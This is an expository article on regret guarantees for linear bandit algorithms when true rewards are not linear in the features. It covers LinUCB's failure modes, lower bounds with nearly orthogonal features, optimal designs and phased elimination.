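# Regret guarantees when the true reward lies outside the assumed linear features

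## Linear reward models, regret, and rewards the features cannot express

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions and observes, with noise, only the reward of the action it has just taken. For example, a news site that picks one article for the top of its page finds out whether the reader clicked on that article but learns nothing about the others. With a handful of actions, the learner can try each one many times and average the results, but with many thousands this becomes too slow. The usual remedy is to describe every action by a few known numbers, its features, and to assume that the expected reward of an action is a weighted sum of them. The learner can then use its experience with one action to predict the rewards of similar ones. The classical guarantees for such learners require this assumption to be exactly true, which it seldom is. Since the mid-2010s, theoretical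 work has studied how much of these guarantees still holds when no choice of weights reproduces the true rewards.

### Regret and the need to explore

Let there be K actions with true mean rewards μ₁, …, μ_K, collected in a vector μ, and let μ⋆ be the largest of them. Over T rounds the learner takes actions A₁, …, A_T. Its regret is the total true reward it loses by comparison with always taking the best action:

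R(T) = T·μ⋆ − [μ(A₁) + μ(A₂) + … + μ(A_T)]

The gap of an action, Δᵢ = μ⋆ − μᵢ, is the expected reward lost by taking it once instead of the best action, so regret is the sum of the gaps of the actions taken. The minimal gap, Δ, is that of the second-best action. Because the gaps use true means, unlucky noise in the rewards does not count as regret. The learner does not know μ⋆, so it cannot compute its own regret, and a guarantee has to come from a proof.

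Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, that is, if R(T)/T tends to zero. A learner with regret √T has lost 10 units after 100 rounds and 100 units after 10,000, so its average loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A learner with linear regret keeps losing the same amount per round.

To get sublinear regret, the learner has to try actions that look inferior, since they may look that way only because it has too little data on them. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes the simplest way to do this, epsilon-greedy. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but with a small probability it takes one at random. If that probability stays fixed, the random choices alone make regret linear. With independent estimates for each action, shrinking the probability at a suitable rate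 brings the average loss per round to zero. A second family of methods directs exploration by adding a margin of uncertainty to each estimate and taking the action with the largest total, so the learner tries actions that either look good or are poorly known.

### Linear rewards and the d√T guarantee

Each action i has a vector φᵢ of d known features, and these vectors form the rows of a K × d matrix Φ. A linear model with weights θ predicts the reward φᵢ·θ for action i, so the vector of all predictions is Φθ. Realizability is the assumption that some θ makes every prediction correct, meaning μ = Φθ. *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) gives a marketing example in which the actions are products, the features are characteristics such as price or popularity, and the weights are what each characteristic contributes to the expected reward.

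The learner estimates θ by least squares. It chooses the weights θ̂ that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed rewards, usually with a small penalty on large weights to keep the calculation stable. Epsilon-greedy can then use the predictions φᵢ·θ̂ instead of separate averages.

LinUCB adds the margin of uncertainty. Li and colleagues introduced the name for a news recommender, at first with separate weights for every article; the version that theorists usually study has one θ for all actions, and many papers call it OFUL. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, gave it the analysis on which later work leans. The algorithm keeps a matrix V, which starts as a multiple of the identity and grows by φφᵀ each time it takes an action with features φ. Around θ̂ it draws an ellipsoid of weights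 that are still plausible given the data, narrow in the directions of feature space that it has sampled often and wide in the others. It then takes the action with the highest reward under any plausible weights, which amounts to maximising

φᵢ·θ̂ + √β · wᵢ, where wᵢ = √(φᵢᵀV⁻¹φᵢ)

Here wᵢ measures how poorly the data pin down action i, and β sets the size of the ellipsoid.

Under realizability, this algorithm's regret is, with high probability, at most of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. If the true θ lies in the ellipsoid, the optimistic value of the chosen action is at least the true value of the best action, so the loss in that round is at most about 2√β times the width w of the chosen action. Taking an action shrinks the widths in its direction, so the squared widths of the actions taken (each capped at 1) sum to at most order d log T. Since β is also of order d log T, the squared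 losses sum to at most order (d log T)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the losses then sum to at most order √(T · (d log T)²), which is d√T log T.

This argument does not depend on K, because the regret comes from uncertainty about d directions in feature space, and further actions that point in the same directions add no uncertainty. Without features, the best attainable regret is of order √(KT) (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017, *Misspecified Linear Bandits*). Ignoring constants and logarithms, features therefore help once K exceeds d². With 100 features and 10,000 actions the two bounds are equal; with a million actions the linear one is ten times smaller. When K is finite and not extremely large, *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, by Chu, Li and colleagues, proves a better bound of order √(dT), in which K enters only through a logarithm.

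No algorithm can do much better in general. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis show that when the set of actions is the unit sphere and T ≥ d², every algorithm has regret of at least 0.006·d√T for some choice of weights. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (2025) extends a lower bound of order d√T to ellipsoids, except for weights so small that even the worst action loses little reward. These are worst-case rates, and when the minimal gap Δ is positive, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues obtain regret that grows only with powers of log T, divided by Δ.

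All the upper bounds in this family require a θ that the ellipsoid can contain. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' first assumption about the data is that there are weights θ for which the expected reward, given everything seen so far, exactly equals the weighted sum of the features. Without this assumption, the first step of the proof fails.

### When no weights fit

Misspecification is the failure of realizability. One can always write

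μ = Φθ + e

for some vector e of leftover errors, one per action; the model is misspecified if no θ makes e zero. The uniform error ε is the size of the largest entry of e under the θ that makes this largest entry as small as possible. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*, measure misfit in this way, and the measure is demanding, since a single badly predicted action among a million is enough to make ε large.

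μ is a point in K-dimensional space, and the linear model can reach only a d-dimensional subspace of it. When K is larger than d, almost every point lies off the subspace, so realizability is a strong assumption that is likely to fail somewhere in nearly any application. Linear models can still be useful when it fails. Click rates, for example, must stay between 0 and 1 and are unlikely to be exact weighted sums of features. Yet when Li and colleagues replayed over 33 million logged events from Yahoo's front page, their linear algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the features.

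A misspecified learner makes two kinds of error. Estimation error comes from limited and noisy data and shrinks as the learner samples more. Approximation error remains even when the learner knows every reward it has sampled exactly. For comparison, Lattimore and colleagues give the ordinary supervised case, in which a learner fits a linear model to N randomly drawn actions and then predicts the rewards of further actions drawn in the same way. Its average squared error is of order d/N + ε². With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, both terms equal 0.01 at 1,000 observations. At 100,000 observations, the first has fallen to 0.0001 and the second is still 0.01.

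LinUCB's margin of uncertainty accounts for only the first term. The width w of an action depends on which features the algorithm has sampled and how often, not on how well the fitted values match the rewards. So the margins shrink even though the predictions may still be wrong. The mild supervised result also depends on the test actions coming from the same distribution as the training actions. A bandit learner doesn't meet this condition, because it moves to whatever action its own fit ranks highest.

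The simplest source of misspecification is a feature that affects the reward but is unavailable to the learner. *Partially Observable Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (2024) treats a case in which part of the context is hidden. In its simulations, a method that assumes the reward is linear in the visible part generally has linear regret against a policy that observes the full context. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Partially Observed Actions*, Dasarathy, Gattani and Jain (2026) study a learner that sees only a random subset of each action's features. Sublinear regret is then impossible in general, but they recover a √T rate when the feature vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace, which an algorithm can learn from the incomplete vectors and use to fill in the missing entries.

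A second source is a wrong functional form, where the learner has the right quantities but the reward is not a weighted sum of them. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) fits a straight line to a true response of x². If the data cover the range from −1 to 1 evenly, the best line is flat, at height 1/3. If they cover only 0 to 1, the best line is x − 1/6, which rises, and if they cover only −1 to 0, it is −x − 1/6, which falls. All three are correct least-squares fits with unlimited data, yet they imply, in turn, that more x is irrelevant, good and bad. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) states the general result that the slopes of a least-squares fit depend on where one samples if and only if the true response is nonlinear. Its companion, *Models as Approximations I* (2014), adds that a linear model looks better over a narrow range than over a wide one, so a learner that has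 sampled only a small region may not detect that the form is wrong.

The third source is mismeasured features. Ghosh and colleagues point out that even a little noise in the recorded features pushes μ off the subspace. They also mention another cause, which is that experts often design features carefully without asking whether rewards are linear in them.

### An example with four actions

In this invented example, a cook can add lemon, sugar, both or neither to a glass of water, which gives four actions. Two yes/no properties, x₁ for lemon and x₂ for sugar, describe each action. The features are (1, x₁, x₂), so the model has a baseline and one weight for each property. Each addition on its own makes the drink worse, but the two together make it much better.

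| Action | Features | True reward | Best uniform fit | Fit to the first three actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First only | (1, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Second only | (1, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Both | (1, 1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.65 | −0.1 |

No weights fit all four rewards. Under any linear model the predictions for "neither" and "both" must add up to the same total as the predictions for the two single-property actions, because both totals equal twice the baseline plus the two weights. The true totals are 1.4 and 0.4. The four errors have to make up the difference of 1.0 between them, so at least one must be 0.25 or more. The weights (0.25, 0.2, 0.2) spread the burden evenly and miss every reward by exactly 0.25. Hence ε = 0.25. (A fourth feature, x₁ times x₂, would remove the misfit altogether, so one can describe this as a missing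 feature or as a wrong functional form.)

This fit gets every value wrong but correctly ranks "both" first. Now suppose that the learner has sampled only the first three actions. The weights (0.5, −0.3, −0.3) reproduce those three rewards exactly, but they predict 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1 for "both", so a learner that trusts them takes "neither" and loses 0.4 in every round. The two fits have the same average absolute error over the four actions, 0.25.

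Value error is the distance between predicted and true rewards, and choice error is the true reward lost by taking the action with the highest predicted reward. Lattimore and colleagues define a standard of success for each. The first requires every estimate to be within some tolerance of the truth, and the second requires only that the chosen action be within some tolerance of the best. Meeting the first with tolerance δ guarantees the second with tolerance 2δ, since at worst the learner underrates the best action by δ and overrates another by δ. For the even fit above, this guarantees a loss of at most 0.5, which doesn't rule out a suboptimal choice because the minimal gap is 0.4. The actual loss is zero, so large value errors need not lead to a bad choice. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) characterises reward vectors for which the best action is still ranked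 first, however large the errors are.

Which of the two fits the learner ends up with depends on which actions its data came from. Banerjee and Gopalan write the least-squares fit as a projection of μ onto the subspace of expressible rewards, weighting each action by its share of the rounds. In the four-action case, the sizes of the errors always add up to 1, and each action's error is inversely proportional to its share, so the least-played actions get the worst predictions. Equal shares give the even fit. If "both" has a smaller share and the other three split the rest equally, "both" still has the highest predicted reward as long as that share is more than one twelfth. At one twelfth the model predicts 0.35 for all four actions, and below that "neither" has the highest predicted reward.

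A bandit algorithm sets these shares itself, based on its current fit. Suppose a purely greedy learner has tried the first three actions often enough to average out the noise and has settled on "neither". Each further round yields a reward of about 0.5, as the model predicts. The model continues to fit the data perfectly, but the learner never tests the prediction of −0.1 for "both", and regret grows by 0.4 per round.

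## Why a uniform approximation error can make regret grow linearly

The greedy learner in the four-action example loses 0.4 in every round because it never tries the one drink that its model underrates. It explores badly and its model is crude, so one might hope that a better algorithm with a nearly correct model would do fine. That hope is only partly justified. In symbols, the uniform error is

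ε = min over θ of maxᵢ |μᵢ − φᵢ·θ|

If the learner knew the weights that attain this minimum, it could take the action with the highest predicted value and lose at most 2ε per round, twice the largest value error. Its regret over T rounds could therefore still be of order εT. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites a lower bound by Bogunovic and Krause, for a related class of bandit problems, showing that no algorithm can avoid regret of this order if it knows only the maximum size of the misfit. But the learner has to find good weights, or at least a good action, from data, and it can lose far more than 2ε per round as a result.

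### The action that an efficient learner neglects

Suppose an algorithm's expected regret is at most αd√T on every linear problem with d features, for some constant α (ignoring logarithms). Ghosh and colleagues prove that the same algorithm then has regret proportional to T on some problem that differs from a linear one in the reward of a single action.

The proof begins with a linear problem that has one best action and c√T others, where c is a constant and each of the others has a reward nearly 1 lower than the best. Each round spent on an inferior action adds about 1 to the regret, so the regret guarantee limits the expected number of such rounds to about αd√T. By the pigeonhole principle, the algorithm takes at least one of the c√T inferior actions no more than about αd/c times in expectation, a bound that does not depend on T.

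By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds three times its mean with probability at most 1/3. Applied to these averages, the inequality implies that the algorithm takes the neglected action at most 3αd/c times and that its regret stays below 3αd√T, each with probability at least 2/3. Both bounds hold at once with probability at least 1/3.

Suppose we raise the mean reward of the neglected action until that action is the best, and change nothing else. The change-of-measure step compares the probability of the same history, meaning a full sequence of actions and rewards, before and after this change. The algorithm follows the same rule in both problems and the other actions' rewards are distributed as before, so the two probabilities differ only by one factor for each observed reward of the altered action. In the histories that matter, there are at most 3αd/c such factors. Their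 product stays above some constant h > 0 that does not depend on T, provided that the rewards the algorithm saw before the change are still possible after it. So with probability at least h/3, the algorithm acts in the altered problem as it would have in the linear one, taking the old best action in all but about 3αd√T rounds and losing reward each time it does.

The constant h can be tiny, but with enough actions the proof barely depends on it. In an invented example, d = 10, T = 100 million and the regret guarantee is d√T = 100,000. The best action yields 0.5 and a million others yield 0. The guarantee allows at most 200,000 rounds on the inferior actions, or 0.2 per action on average, so at least one of them has at most a 0.2 chance of ever being tried. If the true reward of that action is instead 1, then with probability at least 0.8 the learner never tries it and loses at least 0.5 in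 every round, so its expected regret is at least 40 million.

A learner that ignored the features would do better here, with regret of order √(KT), about 10 million. In the general construction K grows like √T, so √(KT) grows like T to the power 3/4, which is sublinear. The theorem does not cover ordinary methods without features because they do not achieve d√T regret on linear problems. It describes a drawback of achieving that regret, and it applies to LinUCB and any other algorithm with the same guarantee.

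The misfit in this proof is large because the alteration has to reverse a gap of nearly 1, so a loss per round of similar size is proportionate. The proof leaves open whether a uniformly small error would protect the learner.

### A good action hidden among nearly orthogonal features

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) showed that a good representation is not sufficient for sample-efficient learning in multi-step decision problems. Lattimore and colleagues recast the paper's construction for bandits.

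Suppose one of K actions yields reward 1 and the others yield 0, without noise. A learner that knows this, but not which action yields 1, can only try actions until it finds the right one. Trying them in random order takes (K + 1)/2 queries on average, and no strategy has a lower worst-case average. To see why, place the rewarding action uniformly at random. Any fixed search order without repeats then finds it at query 1, 2, …, K with equal probability, which averages to (K + 1)/2.

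Next, give each action a feature vector of length 1, in such a way that any two different vectors are almost perpendicular, |φᵢ·φⱼ| ≤ ε. A d-dimensional space has room for only d exactly perpendicular vectors, but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Lattimore and colleagues derive from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on random projections, that K such vectors exist whenever

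d ≥ 8 log(K)/ε²

The logarithm here is natural. Suppose action j is the rewarding one, and set θ = φⱼ. The model correctly predicts φⱼ·φⱼ = 1 for action j. For every other action i, the true reward is 0 and the model predicts φᵢ·φⱼ, which lies between −ε and ε. The linear model is therefore within ε of the true reward for every action.

The same feature vectors achieve this for every possible j, so the learner cannot use them to locate the reward and still needs (K + 1)/2 queries. When a query of action i returns 0, the learner can conclude only that φᵢ·θ lies between −ε and ε, which is true of the weights φⱼ for every j other than i. If the rewards were exactly linear, the same observation would mean φᵢ·θ = 0 and would remove one dimension of possible weights.

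With K = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, the condition requires d to be at least 11,053, and the search takes about 500,000 queries. If the rewards were exactly linear, querying 11,053 linearly independent actions would determine θ. Increasing K to one trillion only doubles the minimum d, to 22,105, but the search then takes 500 billion queries.

The hidden reward need not be 1. If it is δ instead, the vectors only have to satisfy |φᵢ·φⱼ| ≤ ε/δ, which leaves room for more of them in the same number of dimensions. For any tolerance δ > ε, Lattimore and colleagues conclude that there are features, with a suitably large K, for which a learner that must end up within δ of the best action needs at least

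½ · exp( (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

queries in expectation. For d = 1,001 the formula gives these values:

| Tolerance δ | Expected queries, at least |
| --- | --- |
| 2ε | 19 trillion |
| 3ε | 540,000 |
| 5ε | 74 |
| 10ε | 1.7 |

A learner that requires a loss δ close to the model's error ε needs an impractical number of queries, but one that accepts a loss several times larger may not. The bound becomes trivial well before δ reaches ε√d, which is about 32ε here. Lattimore and colleagues have an algorithm that always achieves a loss of at most order ε√d, using a number of queries almost linear in d.

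### The resulting lower bound on regret

To turn this into regret, let the hidden action be as good as the construction permits for a given ε. Its reward is then ε√((d − 1)/(8 log K)), and the learner loses this much in every round until it first takes that action. Up to a constant factor, Lattimore and colleagues obtain

R(T) ≥ ε · √((d − 1)/(8 log K)) · min(T, (K − 1)/2)

for at least one reward vector with uniform error ε, whatever the algorithm. Apart from the logarithm, this is ε√d·T as long as T is no larger than about K/2.

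In the case with a million actions and ε = 0.1, the hidden reward is 1. Over 100,000 rounds, a learner that tries a new action each round until it finds this reward has a 10% chance of success, so its expected regret is about 95,000. A learner that knew the best-fitting weights would lose at most 2ε per round on any problem with this error, or 20,000 in all.

The bound stops growing after about K/2 rounds. Over 100 million rounds, the same search incurs regret of about 500,000 in total, or 0.005 per round. For a fixed number of actions, the bound therefore makes regret linear only over horizons up to roughly the number of actions. That can still include every horizon of practical interest. A web page with ten positions and twenty candidates for each has about ten trillion layouts, which is more than the number of times any site will show its page.

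### When ignoring the features is better

With few actions, the learner can avoid linear regret by estimating each action separately, which gives regret of order √(KT) for K actions over T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is smaller than ε√d·T once T exceeds K/(ε²d). With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, that takes 5,000 rounds for a thousand actions and 5 million rounds for a million actions. The impossibility results concern generalisation from a few actions to many, so they do not apply when the learner has enough rounds to try every action.

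An algorithm can have linear regret even when the problem doesn't make it unavoidable. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can happen to LinUCB with only two actions and a single feature, which equals 1 for the first action and 2 for the second. Suppose the true rewards are −1 and −0.5 (numbers chosen for illustration). Data on the first action alone give a weight of −1, data on the second alone give −0.25, and any mixture gives something in between. All these weights are negative, so the model always ranks the first action higher. As its margins of uncertainty shrink, LinUCB settles on the first action and loses 0.5 per round, even if it has tried the second many times. Averaging each action's rewards separately would quickly show that the second is better.

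Ghosh and colleagues also compared the methods on search-ranking data from Yahoo. They grouped 20,000 records into 500 clusters and treated each cluster as an action with 50 features. The average reward was 1.13, and a linear fit missed the mean rewards by 0.15 on average and by 0.67 at worst. LinUCB had higher regret than a standard method that ignored the features. The clustering makes the test partly artificial, but errors of this size are not unusual.

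A parallel result holds for pure exploration, where the learner only has to identify good actions and its losses along the way do not count. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) shows that each problem has a finite threshold, no larger than the difference between its highest and lowest rewards. If the assumed bound on the misfit exceeds this threshold, the lower bound on the number of samples is the same as for a learner without features. The same lower bound applies to a learner that knows its model is wrong but has no bound on the misfit.

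### How much depends on the features

Soon after Du and colleagues argued that accurate features are not enough for efficient learning, Van Roy and Dong (2019) objected in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*. Earlier analysis had suggested that a sufficiently accurate linear model is enough, and they asked how both could be true. They answered that the features in the hard example are uninformative. One can generate them without knowing anything about the rewards, and they reach error ε only because there are so many of them.

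The hard example requires ε√d ≥ √(8 log K), which is about 10.5 for a million actions. Van Roy and Dong analyse an algorithm that repeatedly takes the action whose predicted reward differs most among the still plausible weights. With noiseless rewards, a known ε and weights of length at most 1, it finds an action within 1/4 of the best whenever ε√d ≤ 1/100, in at most 3d log(1 + 1/(dε²)) trials. For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is at most about 2,760 trials, regardless of the number of actions. So few features could not fit the rewards this closely by accident, so they must carry information about the rewards. Neither result applies when ε√d is between 0.01 and 10.5, although Van Roy and Dong chose 0.01 for simplicity and expect their guarantee to extend somewhat beyond it.

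Du and colleagues anticipated the objection that their example is contrived. They reply that random unit vectors are nearly perpendicular, so almost every choice of features makes their problem hard, and that the last layer of a modern neural network often supplies a very large number of features. But "almost every" refers to features drawn without regard to the reward. Training fits a network's last layer to data, so its features need not resemble a random draw. The objection and the reply can both be right, so in practice, when d is large, knowing that ε is small isn't enough to tell whether the features are informative.

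The lower bounds are also worst-case over feature matrices, and some matrices cause no difficulty. Lattimore and colleagues mention the trivial case in which every feature is zero. If ε is below one half, all rewards then lie within 1 of each other, so a learner with tolerance 1 needs no queries. They also define a measure, λ_q, that depends on the features. It is the largest possible ratio of a linear function's absolute value at any action to its maximum absolute value over q queried actions, when those q actions are chosen to make this ratio as small as possible. Estimating every reward to within ε(1 + λ_q) takes more than q queries, and q queries are enough for any tolerance above ε(1 + 2λ_q).

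Suppose the features are (1, x), with x between 0 and 1 and an action at each end. A linear function on this interval has its largest absolute value at one of the ends, so querying the two end actions gives λ₂ = 1, and two queries estimate all rewards to within just over 3ε however many actions lie between. With the nearly perpendicular vectors, the linear function with weights φⱼ equals 1 at action j and is at most ε at every other action. Hence λ_q is at least 1/ε for every q below K, even if the learner leaves out only one action.

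The factor √d can be much smaller when the features have a regular structure. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) studies kernel models, which replace the list of features with a measure of similarity between actions and can be seen as using infinitely many features. The general bound multiplies ε by the square root of an effective dimension, which replaces d. When the features are sine and cosine waves on an interval and higher frequencies count for less, the factor is only logarithmic, at least for data drawn independently from a fixed distribution. For a learner that chooses its own actions, Maran and Szepesvári fit separate models to separate parts of the domain, so that a misfit in one part cannot distort predictions in another. Under further assumptions on the kernel, the misfit then adds εT to the regret bound, up to logarithmic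 factors, so the bound still grows linearly with T. Many common kernels do not automatically satisfy the conditions of the fixed-distribution result.

One can also restrict the weights, for example by assuming sparsity, meaning that only s of the d weights are nonzero. Lattimore and colleagues were "only modestly optimistic" that this would reduce the blow-up. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, give an algorithm that lists candidate sets of s features and their weights. It then queries actions for which two candidates predict clearly different rewards, and each result eliminates one of them. The algorithm gets to within order ε of the best action after about (d/ε)^s queries. For small s this removes the exponential dependence on d, but Dong and Yang also prove that an exponential dependence on s is unavoidable for any algorithm that achieves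 an error close to ε. The hard example is not sparse, because its weights are a random-looking vector φⱼ in which nearly every entry matters.

### Why supervised prediction avoids the factor √d

The problem with a million actions is easy for supervised learning. Predicting 0 for every action is wrong for only one of them, so the average squared error under uniform sampling is 0.000001. A bandit learner, however, has to find that one action to keep its regret low.

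The same difference appears in least squares generally. Suppose a learner has unlimited data from some distribution over actions. The misfits, each at most ε in size, shift the fitted weights, and therefore the predictions, away from those that attain the uniform error. Averaged over that distribution, the squared shift in predictions is at most ε², because a least-squares fit is a projection and cannot increase the average square of what it projects. At a particular action, the squared shift is guaranteed only to be at most ε² times the action's leverage, a measure of how far its features stand out from the sampled ones. Leverage averages exactly d over the sampling distribution if the sampled features span all d dimensions. Some action therefore has leverage of at least d, and the guarantee there is no better than ε√d. Supervised learning is judged by average error, so the relevant shift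 is at most ε in root mean square, but a bandit learner may pick an action where the shift is large.

Du and colleagues interpret the hardness as a mismatch between distributions. Their assumptions allow efficient supervised learning on any fixed data distribution, but the learner does not know on which distribution it needs to predict accurately. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies regression in which the training and test distributions differ, and limits the difference by the density ratio, the largest factor by which any case is more likely in testing than in training. If a learner samples a million actions evenly and then has to predict the reward of the best one, that ratio is a million. A small uniform error guarantees that some weights predict well under both distributions. In the hard example these are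 the weights φⱼ of the rewarding action, but until the learner tries that action, its data fit the weights of every other untried action equally well.

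## Algorithms that limit the loss when the error is known or unknown

An action's leverage limits how far a misfit can shift the least-squares prediction for that action, and the leverage depends on which actions the learner samples. A learner that chooses its samples well can keep every leverage close to d, which keeps its loss per round within order ε√d for any features and any number of actions.

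### Choosing which actions to sample

Suppose the learner gives action i a share ρᵢ of its samples, and let

G = Σᵢ ρᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ and hᵢ = φᵢᵀG⁻¹φᵢ

The number hᵢ is the leverage of action i. After N samples with noise of variance 1, the model's prediction for action i has variance hᵢ/N. An optimal design is a choice of shares that minimizes the largest leverage, and therefore the largest variance.

By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem of 1960, the smallest possible value of the largest leverage is exactly d if the features span d dimensions. The shares that achieve it also maximise the determinant of G, so a learner can find them with standard optimisation methods. However large K is, an optimal design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different actions, which is 5,050 for 100 features. Lattimore and colleagues use a looser version that allows leverages up to 2d and needs at most 4d log log d + 16 actions,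 a limit that also doesn't depend on K and is about 627 for 100 features.

In the four-drink example, d is 3, and sampling all four drinks equally is an optimal design that gives each drink leverage 3. If the learner samples only the first three drinks, the leverage of "both" rises to 9. The misfit of 0.25 can then shift the prediction for "both" by up to 0.25 × √9 = 0.75. The greedy learner's prediction was off by this full amount, at −0.1 instead of the 0.65 given by the best uniform fit.

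### Why the error grows by at most √(2d)

The proof takes only a few lines. Leave noise aside and let θ be the weights that attain the uniform error, so that μᵢ = φᵢ·θ + eᵢ with every |eᵢ| at most ε. The least-squares weights under the design are

θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σᵢ ρᵢμᵢφᵢ

Substituting for μᵢ splits the sum into two parts. The linear part gives back θ, because Σᵢ ρᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ is G itself. What remains is the effect of the misfit:

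θ̂ − θ = G⁻¹ Σᵢ ρᵢeᵢφᵢ

For any action j, write cᵢ = φⱼᵀG⁻¹φᵢ. The prediction for action j then shifts by

φⱼ·(θ̂ − θ) = Σᵢ ρᵢeᵢcᵢ

Since no error exceeds ε, the size of this shift is at most ε Σᵢ ρᵢ|cᵢ|. The shares add up to 1, so the sum is an average, and an average of absolute values is never larger than the root mean square (a case of Jensen's inequality). The shift is therefore at most ε√(Σᵢ ρᵢcᵢ²). Writing out the squares gives

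Σᵢ ρᵢcᵢ² = φⱼᵀG⁻¹(Σᵢ ρᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ)G⁻¹φⱼ = φⱼᵀG⁻¹φⱼ = hⱼ

and the design keeps hⱼ at or below 2d. So the shift is at most ε√(2d). The prediction φⱼ·θ was itself within ε of the true reward, so every estimate is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the truth, including those for actions that the learner has never sampled. If the sampled averages are also off by up to β because of noise, ε + β replaces ε in the shift.

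A learner that takes the action with the highest estimate therefore loses at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)) per round. With d = 100 features and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.30.

The shift reaches its maximum only if the linear model is off by the full ε on every sampled action and these errors all push the prediction for action j in the same direction. If the signs of the errors were random and the design gave equal shares to at least d actions, the typical shift would be at most ε. But the learner cannot tell which case it is in, and the hard example with nearly perpendicular features shows that a loss close to ε√d is sometimes unavoidable.

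### Phased elimination

With noisy rewards the learner has to repeat its samples, and to keep regret low it should stop taking actions that are clearly bad. Lattimore and colleagues do this with an algorithm called phased elimination:

1. Mark all actions as active and set m to 4d log log d + 16.
2. Find a near-optimal design over the active actions.
3. Take each active action about mρᵢ times.
4. Fit θ̂ by least squares to the rewards from this phase only.
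5. Drop every action whose predicted reward is more than 2√((4d/m) · log(KT)) below the highest prediction.
6. Double m and go back to step 2.

The algorithm fixes its shares before it sees any of the phase's rewards, so, unlike the greedy learner, it cannot be drawn by a bad fit away from the actions that would correct that fit. Within a phase, with high probability, each linear prediction is off by at most 2ε√d from misfit plus √((4d/m) · log(KT)) from noise. The noise term shrinks from phase to phase, but the misfit term stays the same.

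If all true rewards lie within 1 of each other, the regret is, up to a constant factor, at most

√(dT · log(KT)) + ε√d · T · log T

The last factor, log T, arises because the rule in step 5 does not involve ε. The algorithm may drop the best action, but it then keeps another that is at most 2ε(1 + 2√d) worse. This can happen again in each of the roughly log T phases. If ε is known, the algorithm can add a multiple of ε√d to the threshold. It then keeps the best action with high probability, and the factor log T disappears from the second term.

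Ignoring logarithms and constants, the two terms are √(dT) and ε√d·T. They are equal after 1/ε² rounds, regardless of d. For ε = 0.01 this is 10,000 rounds, and with 100 features both terms then equal 1,000. After a million rounds the first term is 10,000 and the second is 100,000, so almost all of the bound comes from the misfit, and more data cannot bring the average bound below 0.1 per round. When K is so large that the first term has to be d√T instead, the two terms become equal later, after d/ε² rounds, which is a million in this example.

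Some papers print the second term as ε√dT, which means ε√d · T but could be misread as ε√(dT). If T were inside the root, the term would be smaller than √(dT) at every horizon, and the misfit would hardly matter.

The guarantee limits the loss, but the algorithm can still settle permanently on the worse action. In the two-action problem on which LinUCB fails, phased elimination also ranks the worse action higher, eventually eliminates the better one, and loses 0.5 per round from then on. The uniform error in this problem is 0.5, so this loss is well within what the theorem allows.

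### Widening the margins of LinUCB

Phased elimination needs a fixed list of actions. In a contextual bandit problem, the available actions and their features change from round to round. On a news site, for example, they depend on the visitor. An action may appear only once, so eliminating it would be pointless. LinUCB handles such problems because it only has to score the actions available in each round, but its margins of uncertainty do not account for misfit.

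Lattimore and colleagues give a small example in which standard LinUCB fails because the rewards are not exactly linear. The true weights are (0.5, −0.5). In the first half of the rounds, the learner has no choice and receives the features (ε, 0) and (0, ε) in turn. Their linear rewards are ε/2 and −ε/2, but a misfit of −ε on the first and +ε on the second changes them to −ε/2 and ε/2. Least squares therefore gives weights close to (−0.5, 0.5), with the signs reversed. In the second half, the learner chooses between an action with features (2, 1), whose reward is 0.5, and one with features (0, 0), whose reward is 0. The model predicts about −0.5 for the first action. If the problem runs long enough for LinUCB's confidence margins to become small, it chooses the second action and loses 0.5 in every remaining round. This loss is the same however small ε is, so standard LinUCB has no guarantee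 of order ε√d·T.

If the learner knows ε, it can repair this by adding a second margin to the score of action i after t rounds:

ε · Σₛ |φᵢᵀV⁻¹φₛ|

Here φₛ is the feature vector of the action taken in round s, and the sum runs over all past rounds. This term is the largest shift that past misfits of size ε could have caused in the prediction for action i. In the example, it is about 3 for the action (2, 1), which is more than enough to make the learner try that action.

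By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most √t · wᵢ, where wᵢ is the width in LinUCB's usual margin √β · wᵢ. A simpler correction therefore replaces √β, which is of order √d, with √β + ε√t. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) arrives at this form. A typical width after t rounds is about √(d/t), so the added margin levels off near ε√d instead of tending to zero. Using the sum itself as the second margin gives regret of order d√T · log T + εT√(d log T).

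### When the learner does not know ε

In most applications, ε is unknown. It is also hard to estimate during learning, because the largest error may belong to an action that the learner has never taken. This matters little when the set of actions is fixed, since phased elimination runs without ε and its regret bound has only the extra factor of log T. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether a similar guarantee is possible without knowing ε when the set of actions changes.

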